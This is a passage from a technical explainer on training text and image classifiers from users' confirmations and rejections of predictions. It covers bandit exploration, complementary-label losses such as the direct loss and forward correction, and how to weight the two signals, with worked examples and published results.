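The bias in the confirmed data arises because the model chooses which class to ask about. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which chance makes the choice. For each input, a program draws m of the K classes at random and asks whether the true class is among them. Su and colleagues prove that the answers are enough to calculate R, the classifier's expected loss on true labels:

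R = m × (mean loss after a "yes") − (m − 1) × (mean loss after a "no")

Here, the loss for an input is the average of its losses on the m classes in the question.

With one class per question, m is 1 and the second term disappears. The only class in the question is the true class whenever the answer is "yes", so the formula becomes

R = mean loss on the confirmed examples, with the confirmed class as the label

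A class drawn uniformly at random from the K classes is the true one with probability 1/K, however easy or hard the input is. The confirmed examples are therefore a random sample of all inputs, and they are enough for an unbiased estimate. Adding the rejections could make the estimate more precise.

The drawback is that confirmations become rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 47,000 random questions would have produced about 470 labels, compared with 25,300 from the model's own guesses.

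Random questions are also very sensitive to careless answers, because most of the proposed classes are wrong. With twenty classes and the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups (γ = 0.79 and δ = 0.55), 92% of the confirmations would be false. Users would probably notice a randomly chosen wrong topic more easily than a plausible one, but even with δ = 0.95, 55% of the confirmations would be false.

Users of a deployed model confirm or reject its best guess. If they are reliable, the probability of a confirmation is 1 for inputs the model classifies correctly and 0 for the rest, instead of 1/K for all inputs. The mean loss on the confirmed examples then covers only inputs the model already gets right, and no weighting can correct for inputs that had no chance of a confirmation. Su and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, since they leave adaptive, non-uniform and noisy questions to future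 work.

### Redeploying the improved model

Retraining changes the model's best guesses, so it also changes which inputs can receive a confirmation. Hu and colleagues compared asking all the yes/no questions about the first model's guesses with saving some for an improved version. When they trained on confirmations only, saving some questions raised accuracy from 66.26% to 69.39% on CIFAR-100, from 35.88% to 39.68% on Mini-ImageNet and from 54.46% to 55.64% on ImageNet.

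Each extra round of questions helps less. With rejections included, a second round added 2.63 points on CIFAR-100, and a third added about one more. Final accuracy also depends on the first model, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 73.76% to 65.06% when that model had 10 labelled images per class instead of 30. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a very weak model guesses right too rarely to collect many labels.

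Redeployment helps only where the new model makes correct predictions that the old one did not. If it still labels every motorcycle post "autos", the next round of confirmed predictions will again include no correctly labelled motorcycle posts.

### Showing users an occasional random class

Developers can close that gap by occasionally showing a class other than the model's best guess, which is called exploring. Researchers call right-or-wrong answers "bandit feedback", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler learns what the chosen machine pays, but not what the others would have paid.

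Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008) introduced a simple algorithm for this setting, Banditron, in *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*. Banditron represents each input as a list of numbers and keeps a list of weights for each class, which determine the class's score. It learns after every prediction:

1. Find the class with the highest score. Show it to the user with probability 1 − r, and otherwise show a class drawn at random from all K. The exploration rate, r, is a small number such as 5%.
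2. Subtract the input from the weights of the highest-scoring class.
3. If the user confirms the class shown, divide the input by the probability of showing that class, and add the result to the class's weights.

The division compensates for how rarely most classes are shown. With twenty classes and r = 5%, Banditron shows its best guess 95.25% of the time and each other class 0.25% of the time. When the best guess is wrong, the true class is shown only once in 400 predictions, but the addition is then 400 times as large. On average, the changes equal those of the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that receives every true label and adjusts its weights only after a mistake. When the best guess is right and the user confirms it, steps 2 and 3 almost cancel out.

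*Efficient Online Bandit Multiclass Learning with Õ(√T) Regret* (Beygelzimer, Orabona and Zhang, 2017) describes an algorithm that is closer to training on confirmations alone, because it updates its weights only after a confirmation. It performed well on four datasets with an exploration rate of about 1%. With much less exploration, it "remains stuck around the initial solution". So confirmations can be sufficient, as long as every class has some chance of appearing and developers record that chance.

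### What exploration costs users

Exploration gives users worse predictions, since a random class is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. Suppose the seed model for 20 Newsgroups, which is right 59% of the time, explores on 5% of requests. For every 1,000 requests, it shows 50 random topics, and users see about 27 more mistakes than they would without exploration. Exploration also reveals the right topic for about one post that the model would have got wrong.

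Kakade and colleagues tested Banditron on about 674,000 Reuters news articles in four categories. Its error rate was 16.3% with 5% exploration, the best exploration rate they tried, compared with 5.3% for a Perceptron that saw every true label. The random predictions account for at most 3.75 of the 11 percentage points of difference. The rest reflects slower learning, although Banditron was still improving at the end.

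Mathematical guarantees limit how fast regret grows, where regret is roughly the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier in a chosen family. Over T predictions, the limit grows as T^(2/3) for Banditron on noisy data and as about √T for Beygelzimer and colleagues' later algorithm. If T becomes a thousand times larger, the limit on regret per prediction falls by a factor of 10 for Banditron and about 32 for the later algorithm.

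The number of classes, K, also matters. Daniely and Halbertal (2013) showed in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* that, when no classifier in the family is perfect, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies regret by at most about √K compared with true labels. For twenty classes, that factor is about 4.5. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* that this increase disappears in the long run if the family contains few enough classifiers, but that the factor of √K is unavoidable for large families. A neural network can represent an enormous number of classifiers, so the result for large families probably applies.

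Exploration can be less wasteful than drawing from all K classes every time. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ListCascade, which starts with random guesses and uses the confirmed ones to learn a list of about K/2 plausible classes for each input. It then guesses only from that list to learn one half as long, and repeats this until one class is left. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) analyses questions about groups of classes, where one "no" can exclude half of the remaining options. Both papers assume that answers are always correct and that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes.

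Unreliable users make exploration harder, because a false confirmation of a rarely shown class also counts 400 times in the example above. Agarwal and Manwani (2021) adapted Banditron to this problem in *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback*. Banditron normally counts a confirmation as 1 and a rejection as 0. In terms of γ and δ, their version counts

- a confirmation as δ / (γ + δ − 1)
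- a rejection as −(1 − δ) / (γ + δ − 1)

With the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups, these values are 1.62 and −1.32. They average 1 when the class shown is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the errors cancel in the long run. This cancellation depends on the rejections, which now have their own weight. Cancelling the errors this way also makes learning less stable, and the limit on the number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(γ + δ − 1), a factor of 2.9 here.

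Agarwal and Manwani also estimate the error rates from the feedback, without a gold-labelled sample, by assuming that each class has at least one unmistakable example. Most of their estimates were close. But when simulated users gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, whether the prediction was right or wrong, the method estimated one of the two error rates at 50% to 52%. That would lower the estimate of γ + δ − 1 from 0.20 to about 0.09 and roughly double every correction.

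For a voice assistant, exploring would mean playing songs it has little reason to think the user wants. The assistant can collect rejections of its ordinary predictions without making these extra mistakes, and the rejections cover many of the inputs that the confirmations leave out. To learn from them, developers need a loss that doesn't require the true class.

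## Turning a rejected prediction into a training target

Developers can train on a rejection by computing a loss from the rejected class's probability alone. They can also use an estimate of which classes the deployed model tends to confuse.

### The direct loss

Suppose the model in training gives a probability of p to the class that the user saw. If users are reliable, the model is in effect predicting a confirmation with probability p and a rejection with probability 1 − p. The loss for a confirmation is the usual cross-entropy, −log p. By the same rule, the loss for a rejection is

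negative loss = −log(1 − p)

With two classes, 1 − p is the probability of the other class, so the formula, −log(1 − p), is ordinary cross-entropy for that class. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) lists it as the negative learning loss, named after a 2019 method for training on noisy labels. "Direct loss" is a simpler name, since the formula uses only the rejected class's probability.

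The loss is 0.05 if the model gives the rejected class a probability of 5%, 0.69 at 50% and 3.00 at 95%. Its effect on the model follows from a short calculation. If the rejected class's score rises by a small amount, softmax raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The logarithm multiplies the change by 1/(1 − p), so the loss rises by p times the amount. Training moves the scores the other way:

- The score of the rejected class goes down in proportion to p.
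- The score of every other class j goes up in proportion to p × pⱼ / (1 − p), where pⱼ is the probability of class j.

The fraction pⱼ / (1 − p) is class j's share of the probability outside the rejected class. The upward pushes therefore add up to p, and most of that total goes to the classes to which the model already assigns high probability.

### One rejection among four topics

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into only four topics, and a user rejects its prediction of "autos":

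| | Autos | Motorcycles | Baseball | Hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Same probabilities without "autos" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push on the score | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Probability after one step | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The second row removes "autos" and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 1. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the pushes in the third, whatever the probabilities are. At each step, the direct loss therefore has the same effect as ordinary training with the second row as the target. Hu and colleagues gave their student model a similar target when they suppressed the rejected class.

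The last row shows the result of adding the full pushes to the scores. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes parameters that also affect every other input. "Motorcycles" started with 60% of the probability not assigned to "autos", but gained 76% of what "autos" lost. Adding to a score multiplies the class's probability, so the class with the largest push grows fastest and its lead increases with every step.

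This is useful if the model's second choice is usually right. In the example, the next deployed model would show "motorcycles" for this post, and the user could then confirm it. Rejections can therefore teach the new model to predict a class that the old model never predicted, which confirmations cannot do. But if the post is about hockey, "motorcycles" still gains the most probability, even though it is wrong. The direct loss falls to zero once "autos" has no probability, however the model divides the rest, so this rejection does not correct the second mistake of ranking "motorcycles" above hockey.

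Another option is to reverse ordinary cross-entropy by training the model to increase −log p, where p is its predicted probability for the rejected class. The gradient on that class's score then has size 1 − p, so it is largest when p is already close to zero, and the loss has no lower bound. The gradient from the direct loss, by contrast, shrinks as p approaches zero.

### Forward correction

Some wrong classes are more likely than others to appear as complementary labels. In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017), Yu, Liu and colleagues give the example of an annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs, and so tends to label a meerkat "not a monkey". Their transition matrix Q gives, for each true class, the probability that each other class appears as the complementary label. Their method, forward correction, uses Q to convert the model's class probabilities into a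 prediction of the complementary label.

For the four topics, suppose that Q is:

| True topic | "Not autos" | "Not motorcycles" | "Not baseball" | "Not hockey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autos | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Motorcycles | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Baseball | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hockey | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the zeros on the diagonal mean that a complementary label never names the true class. To calculate the probability of the label "not autos", multiply the model's probability for each topic by the entry in the "not autos" column, and add the results:

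0.30 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.275

The loss is −log 0.275, or 1.29. "Motorcycles" contributes 87% of the 0.275, "baseball" 11% and "hockey" 2%. These shares replace 60%, 30% and 10% as the training target. Training lowers the scores for "baseball" and "hockey", which the direct loss raised, because their targets are below their current probabilities of 15% and 5%.

A uniform Q makes every wrong class equally likely, so each off-diagonal entry is 1/(K − 1), or 1/3 here. The sum becomes (1 − p)/3, and the loss is −log(1 − p) + log 3. The constant log 3 doesn't affect training, so forward correction with a uniform Q trains the model the same way as the direct loss.

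Yu and colleagues proved that minimising the corrected loss leads to the same classifier as training on true labels, given enough data and a known, invertible Q. The proof assumes that the complementary label depends only on the true class. For example, every motorcycle post must have the same chance of being labelled "not autos", whatever it contains.

When Q is unknown, Yu and colleagues estimate it from 5 or 10 unmistakable examples of each class, called anchor points. They train a network to predict complementary labels, and average its predictions for the anchor points of each class to get that class's row of Q. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three ways of drawing the complementary labels:

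| Complementary labels for each true class | Accuracy with true Q | Accuracy with estimated Q |
|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong classes, equally likely | 73.38% | 42.96% |
| All nine, with unequal probabilities | 78.80% | 70.56% |
| Only three of the nine | 85.32% | 84.60% |

Training on true labels gave 90.78% accuracy. Complementary labels drawn from only three classes brought the model close to this and made Q much easier to estimate. In the uniform case, the network predicted the complementary labels poorly, which made the estimate of Q inaccurate and lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. A developer who knew that the labels were uniform could have avoided this drop by using the direct loss, which doesn't require estimating Q.

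### Estimating Q from the seed model's mistakes

Sharma and colleagues use forward correction for rejected predictions. Their complementary labels come from the seed model's mistakes, so they estimate Q from the mistakes it makes on a validation set, a set of examples with true labels that they keep out of training. For each class c, they follow these steps:

1. Select the validation examples of class c that the seed model misclassified.
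2. For each one, set the probability of class c to zero and scale up the others to add up to 1.
3. Average the results to get row c of Q.

Suppose the seed model misclassified two motorcycle posts. It gave the first post probabilities of 0.60 for autos, 0.30 for motorcycles, 0.06 for baseball and 0.04 for hockey. It gave the second 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.50, in the same order. Removing "motorcycles" and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.86, 0.09 and 0.06 for the first post, and 0.25, 0.13 and 0.63 for the second. The "motorcycles" row of Q is the average of the two posts, which is 0.55 for autos, 0.11 for baseball and 0.34 for hockey.

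A simpler method would be to count the wrong predictions, which would give 0.5 for autos, 0.5 for hockey and 0 for baseball. This matches how rejections arise, because users see only the model's top choice. But counts from a few mistakes are coarse, and the zero would rule out motorcycles as the true class whenever a user rejects "baseball". Averaging the probabilities avoids such zeros, although it includes classes that the model ranked second or third and never showed to users.

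The estimate is weakest for classes that the seed model rarely gets wrong, because their rows of Q depend on very few examples. Q is also specific to one model, so developers need to estimate it again after redeployment, when users are rejecting the new model's mistakes. In a two-class task such as SST-2, Q is fixed because there is only one possible wrong class.

### The unbiased estimator and its negative losses

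An older approach estimates the ordinary loss from complementary labels. In 2017, Ishida and colleagues showed how to make this estimate unbiased, or right on average, if every wrong class is equally likely to appear. Their formula required a loss with a particular symmetry, which excluded cross-entropy. The upper bound on the error falls with the square root of the number of labels but grows at least in proportion to K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Twenty classes therefore require at least 90 times as many labels as three for the same guarantee.

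Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, removed the restriction on the loss. For an input with the complementary label "not k", their estimate is

(sum of the losses for all K classes) − (K − 1) × (loss for class k)

where the loss for a class is what the model would incur if that class were the true one. In the four-topic example, the cross-entropy losses are 0.69 for autos, 1.20 for motorcycles, 1.90 for baseball and 3.00 for hockey, which add up to 6.79. If the post is about motorcycles, there are three possible complementary labels:

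| Complementary label | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| "Not autos" | 6.79 − 3 × 0.69 = 4.71 |
| "Not baseball" | 6.79 − 3 × 1.90 = 1.10 |
| "Not hockey" | 6.79 − 3 × 3.00 = −2.20 |
| Average | 1.20 |

The average equals the true loss for "motorcycles", as it should in theory. But each post normally has only one label, and the individual estimates are far from 1.20. The negative value is a particular problem because, if the label is "not hockey", the model can lower the estimate without limit by moving the probability of "hockey" towards zero. At a probability of 0.001, the estimate is about −10. A flexible network can memorise the label of every training input and lower all the estimates this way, without learning to recognise motorcycles.

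Ishida and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits. The average loss of a simple linear model fell below zero after about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on new images peaked at about the same time, then slowly declined. With a small neural network, the loss turned negative much sooner and accuracy dropped sharply.

Two corrections can reduce this overfitting. Both split the estimated loss into one part for each true class. These parts are never negative with ordinary labels, but they can be with rejected predictions. The non-negative correction replaces any negative part with zero, so lowering it further doesn't reduce the training loss. The gradient-ascent correction reverses the training step for the negative parts, which undoes some of the overfitting.

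### Why slightly biased losses work better

Chou and colleagues argued that the unbiased estimate gives poor training steps. They trained a model with true labels and, at each epoch, calculated the step that complementary labels would have produced. On CIFAR-10, steps from the unbiased estimate were right on average but varied greatly. Steps from the direct loss were slightly biased, but their mean squared error was about 250 times lower.

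In another experiment, they drew a new complementary label for each image in every epoch, and the unbiased loss fluctuated but did not stay negative. The persistent negative loss therefore came from having one fixed label per input. User feedback has the same limitation, because a user normally reacts to one prediction per request.

Their alternative starts from the error that a complementary label can detect, which is 1 if the model predicts the excluded class and 0 otherwise, and replaces it with a smooth "surrogate" loss suitable for training. The direct loss and forward correction are both surrogates of this kind, and the exponential loss e^p is a third. The table gives test accuracy with uniformly drawn, error-free complementary labels. ResNet and DenseNet are two standard image network designs.

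| Loss | Handwritten digits, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80.1% | 10.9% | 29.1% |
| Non-negative correction | 86.7% | 30.8% | 33.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 90.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Forward correction | 89.7% | 50.6% | 54.6% |
| Direct | 94.7% | 47.1% | 53.9% |
| Exponential | 92.5% | 49.2% | 54.4% |

With ResNet, the unbiased loss barely beat guessing. The surrogate losses scored highest on both CIFAR-10 networks, and the differences among them mean little. Forward correction and the direct loss are equivalent here because the labels are uniform, and they scored exactly the same with linear models. But with a small network on handwritten Japanese characters, they scored 64.5% and 76.4%, a 12-point gap that must come from tuning, numerical details or chance.

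*LIBCLL* (Ye, Mai and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software toolkit for comparing such methods, reports a more even result. On CIFAR-10, the direct loss reached 65.5% accuracy and the unbiased loss with gradient ascent reached 58.0%. On the Japanese characters, the unbiased loss did better, with 74.3% against 71.9%. With gradient ascent, the unbiased loss can therefore compete on simple images, but only under the uniform labels it assumes.

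### How much a rejection tells the model

All of these experiments used complementary labels drawn at random, which are much less informative than rejected predictions. With twenty equally likely classes, correctly ruling out one at random gives 0.07 bits of information. If the model gave its prediction a probability of 60% and a reliable user rejects it, the rejection gives −log₂(1 − 0.6), or about 1.3 bits, which is 18 times as much.

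Both figures come from the direct loss, with the logarithm in base 2. They measure how far the rejection shifts the model's probabilities, not how close it brings the model to the right class. If the remaining 40% was spread evenly over the other nineteen classes, the rejection raises the uncertainty about the true class from 2.67 bits to 4.25, because it removes the only strong candidate and doesn't indicate which of the others is correct.

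The figure of 1.3 bits also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If predictions made with 60% confidence are right only 40% of the time, rejections are less surprising and carry about 0.7 bits. Unreliable users reduce the information much further. With the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups (γ = 0.79 and δ = 0.55), a rejection lowers the chance that such a prediction is right from 60% to 36%, instead of to zero, and carries only about 0.16 bits.

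### When the model chooses the excluded class

The theory behind forward correction and the unbiased estimator assumes that a complementary label is drawn based only on the true class. But when a user rejects a prediction, the excluded class is the deployed model's best guess for that particular input, so the same model always proposes the same class for the same post. Two motorcycle posts can have different excluded classes because they contain different words, which the theory does not allow for.

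The unbiased estimator fails in this setting because it relies on the errors for different complementary labels cancelling out across similar inputs. In the four-topic example, users can produce only the label "not autos", so the estimate for a motorcycle post is always 4.71 instead of averaging out to 1.20.

Forward correction has a less obvious problem. For a rejected "autos" prediction, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the topic with the largest entry in the "not autos" column. With the Q above, that topic is "motorcycles". A flexible model trained for long enough would therefore classify every post with a rejected "autos" prediction as "motorcycles", including the posts about baseball. Under the standard theory, baseball posts would also receive the labels "not motorcycles" and "not hockey", which would prevent this. But if the deployed model always guesses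 "autos" for a given baseball post, that post never receives those other labels.

Multiplying by Q can also count the same evidence twice. Q records that the model often mistakes motorcycle posts for posts about cars. A well-trained model already reflects this similarity when it gives "motorcycles" a probability of 30%, so multiplying by Q favours the topic again. The correction makes more sense when the model's second and third choices are unreliable, as they may be for a seed model trained on 1% of the data. Its mistakes on the validation set can then supply information that the model lacks.

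The direct loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a rejection, given the input and the class shown, so it doesn't need an assumption about how that class was chosen. If users are reliable and confirmations and rejections have equal weight per example, the two losses together are lowest when the model's probability for each class shown matches how often that class is right. This guarantee covers only the class shown, so the model still has to learn the probabilities of the other classes from similar inputs, the original labelled set and its confirmed predictions.

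Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, also object to the standard assumptions, pointing out that uniform labels are unrealistic and anchor points may be unavailable. They instead treat each class as a separate yes/no problem and assume that every input outside class k has the same chance of receiving the label "not k". This fits annotators who answer questions about randomly chosen classes. It doesn't fit rejected predictions, even when users are perfectly reliable, because the chance is 1 if the model guessed class k for that input and 0 if it guessed another class. The method therefore removes the need for anchor points but keeps the standard assumption that matters most for rejected predictions, which is that the chance doesn't depend on the input.

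### What human annotators do

Most research on complementary labels uses simulated ones. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) collected real ones on Mechanical Turk. Annotators saw a photograph and four randomly chosen classes, and selected one that did not apply. They mistakenly selected the true class in 2.8% to 5.2% of their answers, depending on the dataset.

The answers were also far from uniform. For CIFAR-10, annotators chose "airplane" and "automobile" unusually often, but for photographs of vehicles they preferred animals such as "bird" and "cat". They tended to pick obviously wrong classes, whereas a deployed model proposes the class that seems most plausible.

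The researchers trained the same network on these labels and on simulated labels that were uniform and error-free. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 photographs into twenty broader classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, simulated | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-20, simulated | CIFAR-20, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 63.76% | 34.77% | 21.37% | 8.02% |
| Forward correction, uniform Q | 64.19% | 34.83% | 21.54% | 8.03% |
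| Forward correction, measured Q | 61.32% | 38.13% | 21.50% | 20.27% |

Ordinary labels gave 82.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.80% on CIFAR-20. Wang and colleagues removed the differences between human and simulated labels one at a time to find out why the human labels did so much worse. When they deleted the wrong labels, accuracy rose towards the level reached with simulated labels. They concluded that errors caused most of the gap, and that the annotators' preferences for certain classes mattered much less.

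An error rate of 3.93% on CIFAR-10 can do so much damage because it makes the contrast between the true class and the wrong classes much weaker. With error-free uniform labels, each wrong class appears 11% of the time and the true class never appears, which is all that identifies it. With the human labels, the true class appears 3.93% of the time and each wrong class 10.7% on average.

On CIFAR-10, annotators who chose at random would have excluded the true class 10% of the time, and the real annotators made 61% fewer errors than that. On 20 Newsgroups, 36% of rejections are false, compared with 59% if users rejected at random, a reduction of only 39%. False rejections are therefore likely to be a serious problem for feedback too, even though each true rejection carries more information.

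On CIFAR-20, the measured Q recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the true labels of the training images, which a product's developers would not have. Its diagonal accounted for mistaken rejections, so the model could allow for them. Sharma and colleagues set the diagonal to zero, which treats every rejection as correct.

The measured Q also made overfitting worse. In a test without the usual random cropping and flipping of images, forward correction with the measured Q peaked at 28.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ended at 15.0%. With a uniform Q, it peaked at 25.6% and ended at 21.3%. A mixture of the two matrices worked better than the measured Q alone. Using a mixture would be a sensible precaution when developers estimate Q from few examples.

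Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that labels depend on the individual photograph. They replaced each label with one drawn at random from the measured row of Q for the true class, and accuracy changed by no more than about 3.5 percentage points. This result is reassuring for crowdsourcing but is weak evidence about rejected predictions. Annotators saw four randomly chosen classes, so the photograph had only a limited influence on the label, whereas in user feedback the input completely determines the excluded class.

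### Deliberately biased labels

Mai and colleagues showed in 2026 that an uneven choice of complementary labels can be a great advantage. With 100 classes, a correct label drawn uniformly carries only 0.014 bits. Their method, Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling (BICL), draws the labels for similar images from the same short list:

1. A pre-trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar images into clusters.
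2. A program draws four classes at random for each cluster and uses the same four for every image in it.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks one of the four that does not apply.
4. The researchers estimate Q from five correctly labelled images per class, and train a classifier with forward correction.

If each cluster contained exactly one class, a label such as "not a lamp" would appear only for the classes with "lamp" on their lists, of which there would be four on average. The label would then narrow 100 possible classes to about four, which amounts to roughly 4.6 bits of information. Nearly all of that would come from knowing the lists, and very little from knowing that the image does not show a lamp.

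The results with forward correction were:

| Dataset | Classes | Uniform labels | BICL labels | Ordinary labels from the same vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.99% | 81.23% | 85.09% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 20.50% | 50.84% | 33.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.53% | 46.70% | 36.49% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 200 | 4.00% | 32.15% | 16.54% |

With twenty or more classes, the complementary labels outperformed ordinary labels from the same vision-language model, which had trouble choosing from a long list. This is partly due to the clustering, since each complementary label also carries information about the image's cluster. That information comes from the pre-trained network, and the ordinary labels lack it.

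This works only if the loss uses Q. With the unbiased loss and gradient ascent, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.37% with uniform labels to 45.65% with BICL labels, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 1% with both types of label.

BICL is weak evidence for using forward correction on user feedback, even though a deployed model's mistakes are also concentrated on a few classes. In BICL, the lists come from outside the classifier and add new information about each image. A rejected "autos" prediction comes from a model that has read the same post, and the classifier in training usually starts as a copy of that model, so the choice of "autos" adds little new information. Mai and colleagues also assume that most labels depend on the true class and not on the individual image. Their gains show what a well-designed set of questions can achieve, but we can't use them to predict how much Q will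 add to ordinary rejections.

### Choosing a loss

For rejections of a deployed model's own predictions, the direct loss is the best default. It doesn't need an estimate of Q, remains valid when the model's prediction determines which class is excluded, and is as accurate as forward correction in the uniform experiments where the two are equivalent.

Forward correction is worth trying if the validation set contains enough mistakes from every class to estimate Q and the model's second choices are poor. Developers should mix the estimate with a uniform Q, re-estimate it after each redeployment, and keep the correction only if it performs better than the direct loss on true labels. Forward correction is the better choice when the excluded classes come from a separate process with a known pattern, as in BICL. The unbiased estimator is suitable only when the excluded class is chosen at random,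 and even then it needs one of the corrections for negative losses.

None of these choices deals with false rejections, which require a robust loss or an explicit allowance for user error. If γ and δ are known, developers can replace 1 − p in the direct loss with the actual probability of a rejection, (1 − γ)p + δ(1 − p). With the pilot's average γ and δ for 20 Newsgroups, the push against a rejected class that the model had given a probability of 95% falls from 0.95 to 0.07, because most rejections of such confident predictions would be user mistakes.

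## Setting a fixed balance between the two signals

To train on both signals at once, developers add the positive loss to the negative loss and decide how much each one counts. The simplest rule is a constant mixture:

total loss = (1 − α) × positive loss + α × negative loss

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and stays the same throughout training. The model learns only from confirmations when α = 0 and only from rejections when α = 1.

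### Ishida and colleagues' combined objective

Ishida and colleagues proposed a mixture of this kind in 2017, for data in which some inputs have ordinary labels and others have complementary ones. Their α was the weight on the ordinary labels, but Ishida and colleagues put it on the complementary labels in 2019, as in the formula above. In that notation, the objective is

(1 − α) × (mean loss on ordinary labels) + α × (K − 1) × (mean loss on complementary labels)

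The factor K − 1 comes from their unbiased estimate.

In their experiments, they fixed α at ½ "for simplicity" and used K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one. With that ratio, α = ½ gives every label the same weight. For example, with ten classes and 100 ordinary labels, there would be 900 complementary labels. Each ordinary label would have a weight of ½ × 1/100 = 0.005, and each complementary label would have a weight of ½ × 9/900 = 0.005.

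The combination had the highest average accuracy in all 24 of their comparisons. The median gain over ordinary labels alone was 3.5 percentage points, and the gains were largest where ordinary labels were scarcest:

| Task | Ordinary / complementary labels per class | Ordinary only | Complementary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, first 5 classes | 113 / 452 | 85.2% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
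| Letters, 25 classes | 22 / 528 | 11.9% | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| USPS digits, first 5 classes | 130 / 522 | 83.8% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| USPS digits, 10 classes | 54 / 488 | 43.7% | 28.5% | 59.3% |

The network was tiny, with a single hidden layer of three units, which may explain some of the low scores. The results are good evidence for using both kinds of label, but not for any particular α. Ishida and colleagues tried only ½ between 0 and 1, and the combined model also had many more labelled inputs than the model with ordinary labels only.

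### Sums and averages

The value of α doesn't determine the balance by itself. It also matters whether developers sum each loss over its examples or average it.

Suppose α is 0.5 and 1,000 predictions drew 650 confirmations and 350 rejections, close to the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups. With sums, every example has the same weight. With averages, the two signals have the same total weight, so each rejection counts 1.86 times (650/350) as much as each confirmation. If developers also use the factor K − 1 from Ishida and colleagues, each rejection counts 35 times as much as each confirmation.

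| Method, with α = 0.5 | Weight of one rejection relative to one confirmation | Rejections' share of the total weight | Probability learned for a class that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 1 | 35% | 60% |
| Averages | 1.86 | 50% | 45% |
| Averages, with K − 1 = 19 | 35.3 | 95% | 4% |

The last column describes a group of similar inputs for which the deployed model predicted the same class and was right 60% of the time. Its values apply when users are reliable and rejections use the direct loss. If one rejection counts w times as much as one confirmation, the group's total loss is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4w). In a two-class task, the 45% that results from averaging would change the prediction to the other class, which is right only 40% of the time.

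The factor of 19 does no harm in Ishida and colleagues' experiments because complementary labels outnumber ordinary ones by the same factor. User feedback has a very different mix of confirmations and rejections because users judge the model's best guess instead of a random class.

A published value of α is therefore hard to reuse without knowing whether the losses are sums or averages. In the example, α = 0.5 with averages is equivalent to α = 0.65 with sums. Sharma and colleagues write both losses as sums.

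Averages also change the weight of each rejection whenever the mix of feedback changes. If the 20 Newsgroups model improved from 59% to 80% accuracy and its users stayed equally careless, rejections would fall from 35% of the feedback to 28%. The weight of one rejection relative to one confirmation would then rise from about 1.9 to 2.6, even though the share of rejections that are false would rise from 36% to 60%.

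The weakness of sums is that the rejections' share of the total weight rises with their number if dissatisfied users respond more often. In the earlier example it rises from 35% to 57%, while averages would keep it at 50%. Sums are the better default when users respond at a steady rate, but averages give some protection when the rate varies.

Developers who train in small batches can average the two losses separately by accident. Sharma and colleagues used batches of eight examples. With separate averages, a single rejection in a batch of that size counts seven times as much as each of the seven confirmations, while in a batch with four of each, all eight examples count equally. Dividing both summed losses by the batch size avoids this.

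### Deriving the balance from the feedback itself

Developers can avoid choosing α by using the probability that the model assigns to each reaction. Katsura and Uchida (2020), in *Bridging Ordinary-Label Learning and Complementary-Label Learning*, point out that a complementary label is equivalent to a list of all the other classes as candidates, while an ordinary label is a list with one candidate. If p is the model's probability for the class that the user saw, the candidates have a total probability of p after a confirmation and 1 − p after a rejection. The negative logs of these probabilities are the cross-entropy and direct losses. If users are reliable, adding these losses with equal weight per example gives the negative log-likelihood of the feedback, a standard training objective.

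For unreliable users, the probabilities include both kinds of error:

P(confirmation) = γp + (1 − δ)(1 − p)

P(rejection) = (1 − γ)p + δ(1 − p)

The two probabilities add up to 1, and the loss for each reaction is the negative logarithm of its probability.

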